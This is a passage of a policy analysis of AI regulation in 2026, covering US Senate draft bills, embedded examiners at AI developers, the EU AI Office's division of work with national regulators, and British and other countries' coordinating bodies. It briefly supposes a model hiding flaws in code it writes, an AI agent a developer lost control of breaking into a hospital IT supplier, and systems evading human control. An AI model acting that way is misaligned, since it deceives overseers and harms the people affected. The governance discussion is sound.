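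On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Days later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* the terms of a draft by Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

Their draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could breach this duty even if it fully followed its own safety framework. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.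 Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts.

A power to block any unsafe model would go further than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because the danger would not have to be imminent. Officials would also have to define "unsafe", and the trial with 153 novices showed that even a large experiment may not establish how dangerous a model is. If the law did not define the term, judges would have to.

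| Plan | Who supervises | What officials or verifiers may demand | Can officials stop a release? | State law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | CAISI, outside NIST | Transparency, incident reports and private audits | Unclear where precautions are inadequate | Three-year preemption | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act replaced its frontier part |
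| FRONTIER Act (July) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Frameworks, audits and incident reports; full access for verifiers | Yes, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Preempts frontier safety duties; states can enforce the federal act | Introduced in the House; not law |
| Warner's bill (July) | Risk Board in NIST; NSA tests models | Access to the model and weights 21 days before release | Only if the developer withholds access | No preemption in the section on testing | Not law |
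| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (September) | Not settled | Designs meant to prevent catastrophe; testing not settled | Yes, subject to court challenge | Overrides state AI laws | Not law; no public text when its terms became known |

The Schatz and Warner proposal for a safety board has not become law either. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. The New York and Illinois laws take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

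### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than most of these bills contain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

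If a developer finished such a model on 1 March, its engineers could not use it to work on the successor until some time between 30 April and 30 May. Evaluators could spend those weeks checking, for example, whether the model hides flaws in the code it writes. Outsiders cannot easily tell which model an engineer is using, so the wait would be hard to enforce without evaluators inside the company.

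David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term can mean that a company shapes a law to burden competitors more than itself, or that it wins over the officials who supervise it. Sacks's charge fits the first meaning better, since the officials in the plan do not yet exist.

The charge has some basis. Anthropic already writes long risk assessments, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to a newcomer's. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and established companies often benefit from rules that make it expensive to catch up with them. On the other hand, a waiting period would most hurt the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, while those behind them gained ground. Spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would also exempt most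 newcomers.

A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to look closely at who would bear the cost, but the rule may still be necessary. Legislators could keep the duties that bind Anthropic and its largest rivals and drop any that would mainly burden companies too small to train a dangerous model.

### Examiners inside the company

Placing evaluators inside the laboratories would make AI supervision more like banking supervision. At the largest American banks, teams of federal examiners work on the same bank all year. They read internal reports, question staff and can ask for corrections before anything goes wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps resident inspectors at commercial power plants.

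This kind of continuous supervision suits companies that change their models every few weeks and use them internally before anyone else sees them. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after its security team documented it. An examiner with access to the team's files could have told the Australian government within days. Examiners could also give a second opinion on whether an incident meets the legal definition.

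Placing examiners at developers need not be expensive. Ten examiners at each of six developers, at $250,000 per examiner a year, would cost $15 million a year. That is more than CAISI's current budget but only 15% of the $100 million in the June draft. Finding 60 qualified examiners would probably be harder than funding them.

The main danger is capture in the second sense. Examiners who spend years at one company may come to share its view of what is normal and hope for a job there. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found its staff too deferential to the banks. Frontier developers can pay engineers several times a government salary, so the temptation to seek a job there would be at least as strong as in banking.

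Bank supervision has sometimes failed for reasons other than capture. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades in London in 2012 although dozens of examiners were assigned to the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had told its regulator too little about the trades. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had identified many of the problems and had 31 open findings when the bank failed in 2023, but they had not made the bank fix the problems in time. Examiners at an AI developer would therefore need the right to inspect any system without asking first, and a superior who could quickly issue orders based on their findings.

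The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have much of this access, and serious cases would go to the Secretary of Commerce. But they would be private firms paid by the companies they assess, like the auditors in Illinois. The bill tries to counter this conflict of interest by requiring verifiers to be licensed and having Congress's audit office report each year on their independence. Government examiners would not depend on a developer's fees, so they are the better choice for the most serious risks, if the government can recruit them.

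Banking law also offers some protection against examiners favoring a bank in the hope of a job there. Senior federal examiners may not work for a bank they recently supervised until a year after they leave the government. The same rule would be a greater burden in AI, because engineers have only a handful of frontier developers to choose from and might refuse the government post for that reason. Letting examiners move to a competitor of the developer they supervised would put that developer's trade secrets at risk.

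Regularly rotating examiners between companies would be easier to accept. The agency could also have a separate team ask every developer the same question at the same time, such as how each keeps its agents inside a test environment. An examiner who has seen only one company's answer may think it adequate until colleagues explain what the other five companies do.

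## How the European Union divides work between the AI Office and other regulators

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has exclusive power over general-purpose models. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products that companies build on those models.

### Models and systems

The AI Act calls such a product an AI system. It consists of a model and everything people need to use it, such as written instructions, a connection to a company's files and a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models.

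National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems. Their name comes from product safety law, under which similar authorities take dangerous toys off the market. The AI regulators can demand a system's documentation and the data used to develop it, order corrections and impose fines. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

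The division makes sense when a problem involves only the model or only the system built on it. It would be wasteful for 27 countries to investigate the same training run, and officials who know banks and national credit law are best placed to check a lending tool. Cases are difficult when a system does harm because of a problem in its underlying model.

### Systems that the AI Office supervises

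The AI Act of 2024 let the AI Office monitor AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. A law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, made this power exclusive and extended it. According to Osborne Clarke's comparison of the old and new texts, the Office now also supervises systems made by another company in the model developer's group, and any system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine.

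*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. ChatGPT therefore comes under the AI Office on both grounds. A chatbot inside Instagram would come under the Office even if Meta had licensed the model from another company.

The Office's exclusive power covers the provider but not its customers. If an insurer uses a developer's own chatbot to answer claims, the Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the insurer.

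National authorities still supervise several kinds of system even if one company made both the system and the model. These include systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure and systems for the administration of justice. The last exception in the regulation covers systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, although CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes it as covering systems "used for law enforcement". Under the regulation's wording, a national authority supervises a police force that builds its own tool on its own model, while the AI Office supervises a developer that sells a finished tool to the police.

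A national authority that suspects a violation by a provider the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it. The authority sends the request through its country's single point of contact and must name the provider, describe the facts and give reasons. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. Before withdrawing a system from a country's market, the Office must notify that country's authority.

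The text of the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), makes the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the first step in assessing AI systems on very large platforms. The Commission, which includes the AI Office, enforces that act through a different team. Officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the AI Office may have to request documents that its Commission colleagues already have.

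According to Uuk, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface has proposed that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix. This would help them agree on which risks matter most, but it would not remove the limit on sharing evidence.

### Financial, medical and data protection authorities

For many systems the national authority is one that already supervised the field before the AI Act.

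| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the model's developer | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A bank's own credit tool | Financial supervisor |
| Diagnostic software | Medical device authority |
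| A police force's own facial recognition system | Data protection authority, or an equally independent body |
| A system used by an EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Financial supervisors are responsible for high-risk systems that banks and insurers provide or use in direct connection with financial services. A country can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. The national authority should tell the European Central Bank about anything relevant to the soundness of a bank under the euro area's common supervision.

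Medical device authorities apply the AI Act alongside the law on devices. Where device law has an equivalent procedure for dealing with dangerous products, that procedure replaces the AI Act's. For devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so if diagnostic software misses a tumour, the manufacturer reports the injury under device law.

The AI Act requires countries to assign supervision of high-risk systems in policing, migration and justice to their data protection authorities or to an equally independent body. Data protection authorities also keep all their powers over personal data under data protection law, even when another regulator is investigating. The Italian authority that blocked ChatGPT in 2023 could act on the same grounds today.

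The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also oversees their AI systems. If the European Parliament used a chatbot to rank job applicants, the Supervisor would investigate the Parliament and could fine it.

### A bank's credit assistant

Suppose an Irish bank launches a credit assistant in January 2028, built on an American developer's model that the bank accesses through an API. The assistant reads an applicant's credit file and recommends whether to lend. As in the earlier example, it sometimes mishandles second family names and so overlooks years of repaid loans.

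The bank refuses a loan to a customer with two family names. She can ask the bank to explain the assistant's role in the decision. She can also complain to the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises the bank and so also investigates the assistant. The European Commission set up the AI Office's online complaint tool for systems that the Office supervises, and the assistant is not one of them.

The Central Bank can start testing the assistant without knowing anything about the model. It might submit 500 credit files twice, once with one surname and once with two, and find that the recommendation changes in 40 of them. It should also submit some files twice without any change, because language models can give different answers to the same question. If the surname still appears to affect the recommendations after this check, and the assistant breaks the Act's rules, the Central Bank can order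 the bank to correct the problem within a maximum of 15 working days. The bank could join the two names before the file reaches the model, or switch the assistant off.

Ireland's equality body can also ask the Central Bank for the documents it needs. If these are not enough to determine whether the bank discriminated, it can ask the Central Bank to organise a test.

The Central Bank needs to know more about the model to find out why the assistant fails. The bank's own instructions may have caused the confusion, or the developer may have trained the model on too few Spanish names. The cause matters for the bank's liability and for every other company that uses the model. But the bank has only the documents that the developer gives its customers, and those don't have to describe what the developer did about bias.

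If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, the Act lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information itself. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days, and it can use its own powers to get that information from the developer.

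### Where the request can stall

There might be no basis for the request before 2 December 2027, when the Act's requirements for credit tools begin to apply. Until then the Central Bank would have to rely on other laws, such as those on consumer credit. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, high-risk systems already in service on that date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank that launched the same assistant in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for some time. It might lose the exemption when the developer retires the model and the bank has to switch to a new one, though the bank could argue that its own design had not changed.

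The bank may also classify its assistant as low-risk, for example by saying that it only prepares files for a human decision. The Central Bank would then have to show that the system is high-risk before it could enforce the stricter rules.

Next, the Central Bank has to show that it has made "all appropriate efforts" to get the information elsewhere, a phrase the Act does not define. A cautious official might write first to the bank and then to the developer in California, waiting for a reply each time, before the 30 days begin.

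The AI Office may not have the answer either. It can pass on the developer's description of its training data in a few days. But if the developer never tested the model on names with two surnames, there will be no record of how it handles them. The Office would have to ask the developer for new tests or run its own, which could easily take longer than 30 days. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its stronger powers, including the power to evaluate the model, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to reply.

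Even a clear answer might not get the model fixed. The developer may have kept all the documents the Act requires and broken no rule. The Commission can order safeguards only against systemic risks, and a fault with surnames probably isn't one. Withdrawing the model would be a drastic response. The bank would fix its own assistant, but the developer would correct the model only if it chose to or if its customers insisted.

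A hospital using the same model might never hear about the fault. The Central Bank must inform the Commission and other countries if it finds that a violation extends beyond Ireland, but the bank's assistant may operate only there, even though the model is used across Europe. Within Ireland, the government need only facilitate coordination between authorities under the Act. The Central Bank would do more good by phoning the medical regulator than by following most of the formal procedures.

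If the developer had instead sold the bank a finished credit assistant, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the Central Bank would supervise the bank's use of the assistant. Information about the model would be easier to get, because the Office could investigate the model and the assistant together. But the two authorities would have to agree on whether the assistant or the bank's use of it was at fault.

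### The AI Board and joint investigations

The European Artificial Intelligence Board is the main forum where national authorities and the AI Office meet. Each member state has one representative. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the AI Office provides the secretariat but has no vote. The Board advises on how to apply the Act and gives opinions on the Scientific Panel's alerts. It cannot settle disputes between authorities or order an authority to open a case.

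The more practical work happens in its standing group of market surveillance authorities, where officials can compare cases. If the Irish representative described the surname fault there, a Portuguese colleague might recognise it from a complaint in Portugal.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board adopted rules for an elected chair with a two-year term at its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026. Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the six-month presidency of the EU Council. A two-year term should help with investigations, since few finish within six months.

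Authorities can also propose joint investigations, with or without the Commission, and the AI Office helps to coordinate them. Each investigation must concern a category of high-risk systems that presents a serious risk in at least two countries. For example, Irish and Portuguese supervisors could jointly examine credit assistants built on the same model, share the cost of testing and call on members of the Scientific Panel. A fault that affected a bank, a hospital and a recruiter only in Ireland would not qualify, although the need for a joint investigation might be greatest in such a case.

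### Complaints from downstream companies

Companies that build systems on another company's model can complain directly to the AI Office if they believe the developer has broken the Act, so the bank does not have to wait for its supervisor. The complaint must identify the developer's contact point, describe the facts and name the provisions concerned. The bank could add its own test results, which might be the best evidence the Office gets.

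The complaint must allege an infringement. The bank could therefore report that the developer withheld information it was required to provide, but not only that the model handles Spanish names badly. The Act sets no deadline for the Office to answer a complaint, whereas a national authority can expect a decision within four months when it asks the Office to examine a provider under its supervision. A company may also hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on. The Office promises confidentiality, but a developer could probably guess which customer had complained about a fault in a credit tool.

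A company that buys a finished product rather than building one has no such right to complain about the model's developer. If the bank had bought its assistant from a software firm, the firm would have to make the complaint.

### Countries without an authority

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had a single point of contact on the Commission's official list, according to the newest dated official count (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the list's eight entries, for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption.

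An unofficial count by the Future of Life Institute is slightly more favourable. In June 2026 it found that nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems. Twelve had partly done so or had draft laws, and six had named no authority. The nine include Finland, Hungary, Malta and Denmark, but none of these four has an entry on the Commission's list, so the list probably understates progress.

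Denmark shows how hard it is to count the countries that have named regulators. The institute cites a Danish law that named the Agency for Digital Government and took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no way for people to complain. Perhaps the Danish law covers only some of the Act's rules.

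In a country without an authority, nobody can enforce the bans and transparency rules that already apply to most systems or ask the AI Office for information about a model. *Single Point of Contact*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the contact point as the central link to the AI Office and to authorities in other countries. Without a contact point, even a well-informed regulator has no formal way to ask the Office to examine a provider the Office supervises.

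The delay also affects the authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, which all 27 countries have named. Under the amended Act, these authorities must send their requests for documents to the market surveillance authority. In countries without one, they have to rely on whatever powers other laws give them.

Governments' delays in appointing national authorities also helped to postpone the high-risk rules. The Omnibus gives these delays as one reason for moving the start date from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The other main reason was that technical standards were missing. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, found that only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared. The Commission can take a country to court for failing to name an authority, but so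 far the governments that missed the first deadline have gained more time for their companies.

### Centralise or simplify?

The arguments for giving the AI Office more of this work are that enforcement would be more consistent and that expertise is scarce. If each of the 27 countries hired five engineers who could test a language model, they would need 135, almost as many people as the whole AI Office employed in July. Different authorities may also interpret the same rule differently. *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concludes that their enforcement is now a greater challenge to the single market than the rules themselves.

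On the other hand, the Office has no special knowledge of lending or medicine. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that banks have used machine learning for decades and that their supervisors have long experience of testing such models. A central office would also have to handle complaints in all the EU's languages and account for differences in national credit law. If it fell behind or came under political pressure, no other authority could take over its cases. The Omnibus already creates this danger for chatbots by giving the Office exclusive powers, which prevent national authorities from acting against chatbot providers under the AI Act.

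Countries have organized this work very differently. Cyprus gave all of it to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided it among 15 existing bodies. A single authority is easier for companies and complainants to find, but it may know little about hospitals or banks. Ireland's 15 bodies have that knowledge, but each will see few AI cases and struggle to keep an AI specialist busy.

Novelli and colleagues prefer a compromise, a "competence center" inside an existing authority such as a banking or network regulator. It would bring lawyers and computer scientists together for particular cases. In the Irish example, such a team could design the test with two surnames while the Central Bank's staff judged the lending decisions. They acknowledge that even one such centre might have trouble recruiting technical staff. At EU level they favour a similar mixture, with a Commission department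 working alongside one or more agencies that have some independence from it.

The Omnibus centralised some work and gave other work to sector regulators. It moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act and into machinery law. By August 2027 the Commission must also decide where other product laws protect people well enough to replace particular requirements of the Act. Manufacturers will have fewer overlapping duties, but an official tracing a fault through several products may have to deal with more than one set of rules.

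Most of the obstacles in the bank case would remain if the AI Office took over supervision of the bank's assistant, because they concern what the developer has tested and what the Commission can order. Smaller changes would help more, such as setting an EU deadline for answering requests to evaluate a model. The EU could also require that when one authority finds a fault that may come from a shared model, the AI Office alert the others. The Office would also need to know which companies use that model, but no EU register currently lists them.

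## Countries that rely on sectoral regulators and a central coordinating body

In 2023, the British government decided to leave AI supervision to existing regulators rather than create a new one, and to monitor risks that span more than one regulator's remit itself. Several other countries have similar arrangements, but their central bodies differ greatly in what they can require of regulators and developers.

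### The British white paper

In its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the British government set out five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge harmful decisions. The principles had no legal force, so each regulator could apply them only through its existing powers. Ministers expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles, but had not done so when they lost office in July 2024.

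Britain, for example, has no AI-specific rules for financial companies, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies partly on its Consumer Duty, which requires companies to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank whose credit tool mishandled second family names could break that duty whether a language model or an employee made the mistake.

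The white paper also listed seven central functions, meaning jobs that no single regulator could do well.

| Central function | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the framework works | In February 2024 the government promised to consult on a plan for this |
| Helping regulators apply the principles consistently | Officials issued initial guidance in February 2024 and planned a steering committee with regulators |
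| Assessing risks across sectors | A team in the science department began a register of AI risks |
| Scanning for new developments | The same department took this on, and UK AISI now does much of it for frontier models |
| Supporting innovators | Four regulators ran a joint advice service as a one-year pilot from April 2024 |
| Education and awareness | The government published introductory guidance on testing and assuring AI systems |
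| Compatibility with other countries' rules | Britain hosted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and later signed the Council of Europe's AI convention |

Most of these functions are advisory. The team that assesses risks cannot tell a regulator to open a case, and British regulators are largely independent of ministers for good reasons. Rijo (2026) points out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that Britain has also yet to ratify the convention.

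Responsibility for AI in the UK moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department and attends Cabinet, which should make it easier to get other departments to cooperate. But in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) still found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI".

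### Skills and powers

At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for applying the principles, and their answers showed that their resources were unequal. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had about 60 AI specialists. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which works on discrimination, had a total budget of £17.1 million, unchanged since 2016.

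The government offered regulators £10 million to build their skills. Split equally among 13 regulators, this would be about £770,000 each, enough to employ perhaps seven specialists for a year.

Funding was still the main complaint two years later. On 4 February 2026, officials from Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the equality commission gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to Computer Weekly, they called for more funding and closer cooperation, and warned that new legal powers alone would not be enough. In other evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness described regulators as "not well resourced or empowered to address AI" and said that education regulators had no explicit responsibility for technology in schools.

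Financial regulators were more confident. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, told the Treasury Committee that their framework sufficiently protected consumers and the financial system, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*. Their confidence is partly justified, since they can inspect any bank and hold named managers responsible, but those powers don't extend to the developer of a bank's model.

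The committee criticised the regulators for waiting to see what would happen. Law360's *Lax AI Policy In UK Finance Sector Risks Harm, MPs Warn* (2026) reports that the committee wanted practical FCA guidance by the end of 2026, including on who in a company is accountable when AI causes harm. HFW's *AI in financial services* notes that the committee did not ask for a separate AI regime for finance. That seems right for lending decisions, where the existing duties are broad enough and companies mainly need to know how they apply.

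### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four regulators coordinate much of their digital work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The ICO, Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority set it up in 2020, and the FCA joined as a full member the next year. The forum has a chief executive, a small staff and an annual work plan. Its members do joint research, compare how they interpret overlapping laws and answer some companies' questions together.

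Suppose a start-up wants to sell a chatbot that reads people's bank statements and suggests investments. The FCA decides whether the suggestions count as regulated financial advice, and the ICO decides whether the start-up may use the statements for this purpose. Under the forum's pilot advice service, the start-up could send both questions in one form and get a joint answer. Without the service, the start-up might redesign the product for one regulator and then find that the other objects to the new design.

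The forum cannot investigate companies, impose fines or settle disputes between its members. In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended a stronger statutory board, with a legal duty on regulators to cooperate, but the government preferred to keep the arrangement voluntary. Voluntary cooperation works well for joint guidance, which benefits every member, but is less reliable when one regulator would have to give up staff or delay its own case to help another.

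The forum is also limited by its membership. If a bank, a hospital and a recruiter all used the model that mishandles second family names, the forum would bring together the FCA and the ICO, but not the equality commission or the medicines regulator, which is responsible for diagnostic software. These two non-members can take part in particular projects, but someone would first have to notice that the three cases were connected.

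### Developers outside the regulators' fields

The white paper left a gap in the oversight of foundation model developers. Regulators supervised companies that used AI, but none had foundation models as its remit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in *Keeping an eye on AI* (July 2023) that these models could "fall through the cracks between different sectoral regulators". It also expected that if every regulator assessed the same model separately, companies would face overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands.

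The institute proposed a central body that would monitor developers directly and have formal links to the regulators. In the surname example, the three regulators would each report a puzzling complaint to the central body. Its staff would see that all the products used the same model, ask the developer what it knew about names, and send the answer to all three regulators. The staff would not need to know much about credit law or penicillin allergies, because the regulators would supply that knowledge.

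This proposal gives sectoral regulators and the central body the tasks each can do best. The institute observed that medical and care regulators already knew the makers of diagnostic tools and could judge how a tool fitted into a hospital. A central body with its own links to developers could look for a common cause of problems. But the plan would work only if regulators recorded which model each product used.

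The institute also wanted the government to start small pilots immediately. One would create a public collection of AI failures, including incidents regulators knew about but had not published. Another would ask developers to notify the government before large training runs. The institute cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, in which 96 percent agreed that leading developers should report safety incidents and near misses to state bodies.

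Britain built part of this four months later when it founded UK AISI, but UK AISI was not designed to take a bank supervisor's complaint about surnames and get an answer from the developer.

### Whether existing powers can fill the gap

Britain has a regime for supervising suppliers that many financial companies share. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if the failure of its services could threaten financial stability. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then demand information from it, commission expert reviews, require it to test how it would cope with a disruption, and restrict the services it provides to financial companies. Their detailed rules have applied since January 2025.

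The Treasury could designate a developer if enough banks depended on its model. By January 2026, however, it had not designated anyone, and the Treasury Committee urged it to use the power for important cloud and AI providers. Regulators also focus on whether an outage or a cyberattack at the supplier could spread through the financial system, which is the wrong risk for many purposes. A model that runs without interruption but wrongly rejects 200 loan applicants would be unlikely to threaten financial stability. The regime would not help a hospital using the same model.

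The ICO can directly demand documents from a developer that processes personal data about people in Britain, audit it, and fine it up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. These powers would be useful in the surname case, since data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and used fairly. They would be much less useful for finding out whether a model can help somebody make a virus. Ofcom has strong powers under the Online Safety Act, but they cover certain online services and the content people encounter there, so they don't extend to a model inside a bank's software.

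The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was still before Parliament at the end of November 2026, would extend the rules for essential services to data centres and managed IT providers. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), companies would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These reports would help officials respond when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's IT supplier, but officials would not learn from them that the developer had lost control of the agent a week earlier.

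Determined regulators could learn a good deal about a model by combining these powers, which together cover more than critics sometimes admit. But no regulator can require a developer to test for severe risks before release, or to delay a release if the tests go badly.

### The call for a bill

The UK government promised a law on the most powerful models in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness complained that officials described the law's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". No bill had appeared when the Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026.

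In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that British law applies mostly when somebody uses an AI system, which lets powerful developers pass liability on to customers who know less about the risks. The committee also said that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop a release they consider unacceptable.

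The committee's main recommendation was an AI bill with a single independent oversight body. The body would receive concerns from the public, monitor risks, issue codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. Everyone in the supply chain would have duties suited to their role, and systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before use. Rijo reports that the committee would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk causing widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control.

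A single body would give people one place to complain, which is an advantage over 13 regulators. Requiring it to approve every high-risk use in advance is harder to support, because it would have to judge thousands of hiring and policing tools while also trying to understand frontier models. It would probably do better to leave most of those tools to existing regulators and concentrate on developers and on harms that cross sectors.

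The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to that position in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report identified ten gaps, including no legal right of access to models, no compulsory incident reports, no independent checks of developers' claims and no power to halt deployment. It stressed that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about safety. The committee wanted targeted rules and a duty on developers to prevent harm, not just a larger institute.

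Ministers were undecided for much of the autumn. In September a government spokesperson said that people "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

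The government answered the human rights committee on 20 November, six days after the deadline given in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). It emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### The prime minister's plans

Burnham set out four principles on 30 November. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. And developers should build AI for beneficial purposes and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

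In evidence to Parliament, reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". They would resemble the examiners whom Anthropic's chief executive has proposed for the United States. Britain would struggle to do this alone, since most of the labs are in California.

Burnham wants other governments to adopt the principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, with the November 2027 summit as the target. At home, the Budget provided £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham is also creating a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It could settle disputes between departments that the old central functions could only report. It gains no power over developers, and regulators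 can still set their own priorities.

Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, though he accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards sooner. The government has no timetable for a bill, and if ministers wait for the summit, one is unlikely to become law before 2028.

On 6 December Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds went further and rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law could make Britain lose access to foreign technology. The danger is real but easy to exaggerate, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models in the EU despite its binding rules, though the EU is a much larger market. Britain also lost early access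 to new models for 17 days in 2026, when it had no such law.

A modest bill could avoid most of this risk. It could require developers that sell in Britain to report serious incidents and answer questions from a central body, but let them reuse reports and tests already prepared for the EU or California. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports calls at an event for much more, including licences for advanced AI. Speakers there also wanted to give UK AISI a statutory basis, which would be a natural place to start.

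### Coordinators in other countries

Other countries have put the coordinating job in anything from a president's committee to a data protection authority.

| Country | Who coordinates | Authority over other public bodies | Authority over developers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Ministers, with a voluntary regulators' forum | Little over independent regulators | None specific to foundation models | Policy; no AI statute |
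| South Korea | Committee chaired by the president; science ministry | Public bodies must plan a response to its recommendations | The ministry can investigate, order corrections and fine | Statute in force since January 2026 |
| Japan | Headquarters chaired by the prime minister | Strong within Cabinet | Can investigate and advise; no fines | Statute fully in force since September 2025 |
| India | Proposed governance group of ministries and regulators | Advisory | None of its own | Non-binding guidelines of November 2025 |
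| Brazil | Data protection authority | Would set general rules and coordinate regulators | Would regulate and fine where no sectoral regulator is responsible | Bill; passed by the Senate in December 2024 |
| Australia | Industry department, with an AI safety institute | Little over independent regulators | None specific to foundation models | Policy; legislation planned for 2027 |
| United States, hub and spoke | A technical agency such as NIST | Advisory | None of its own | Proposal |

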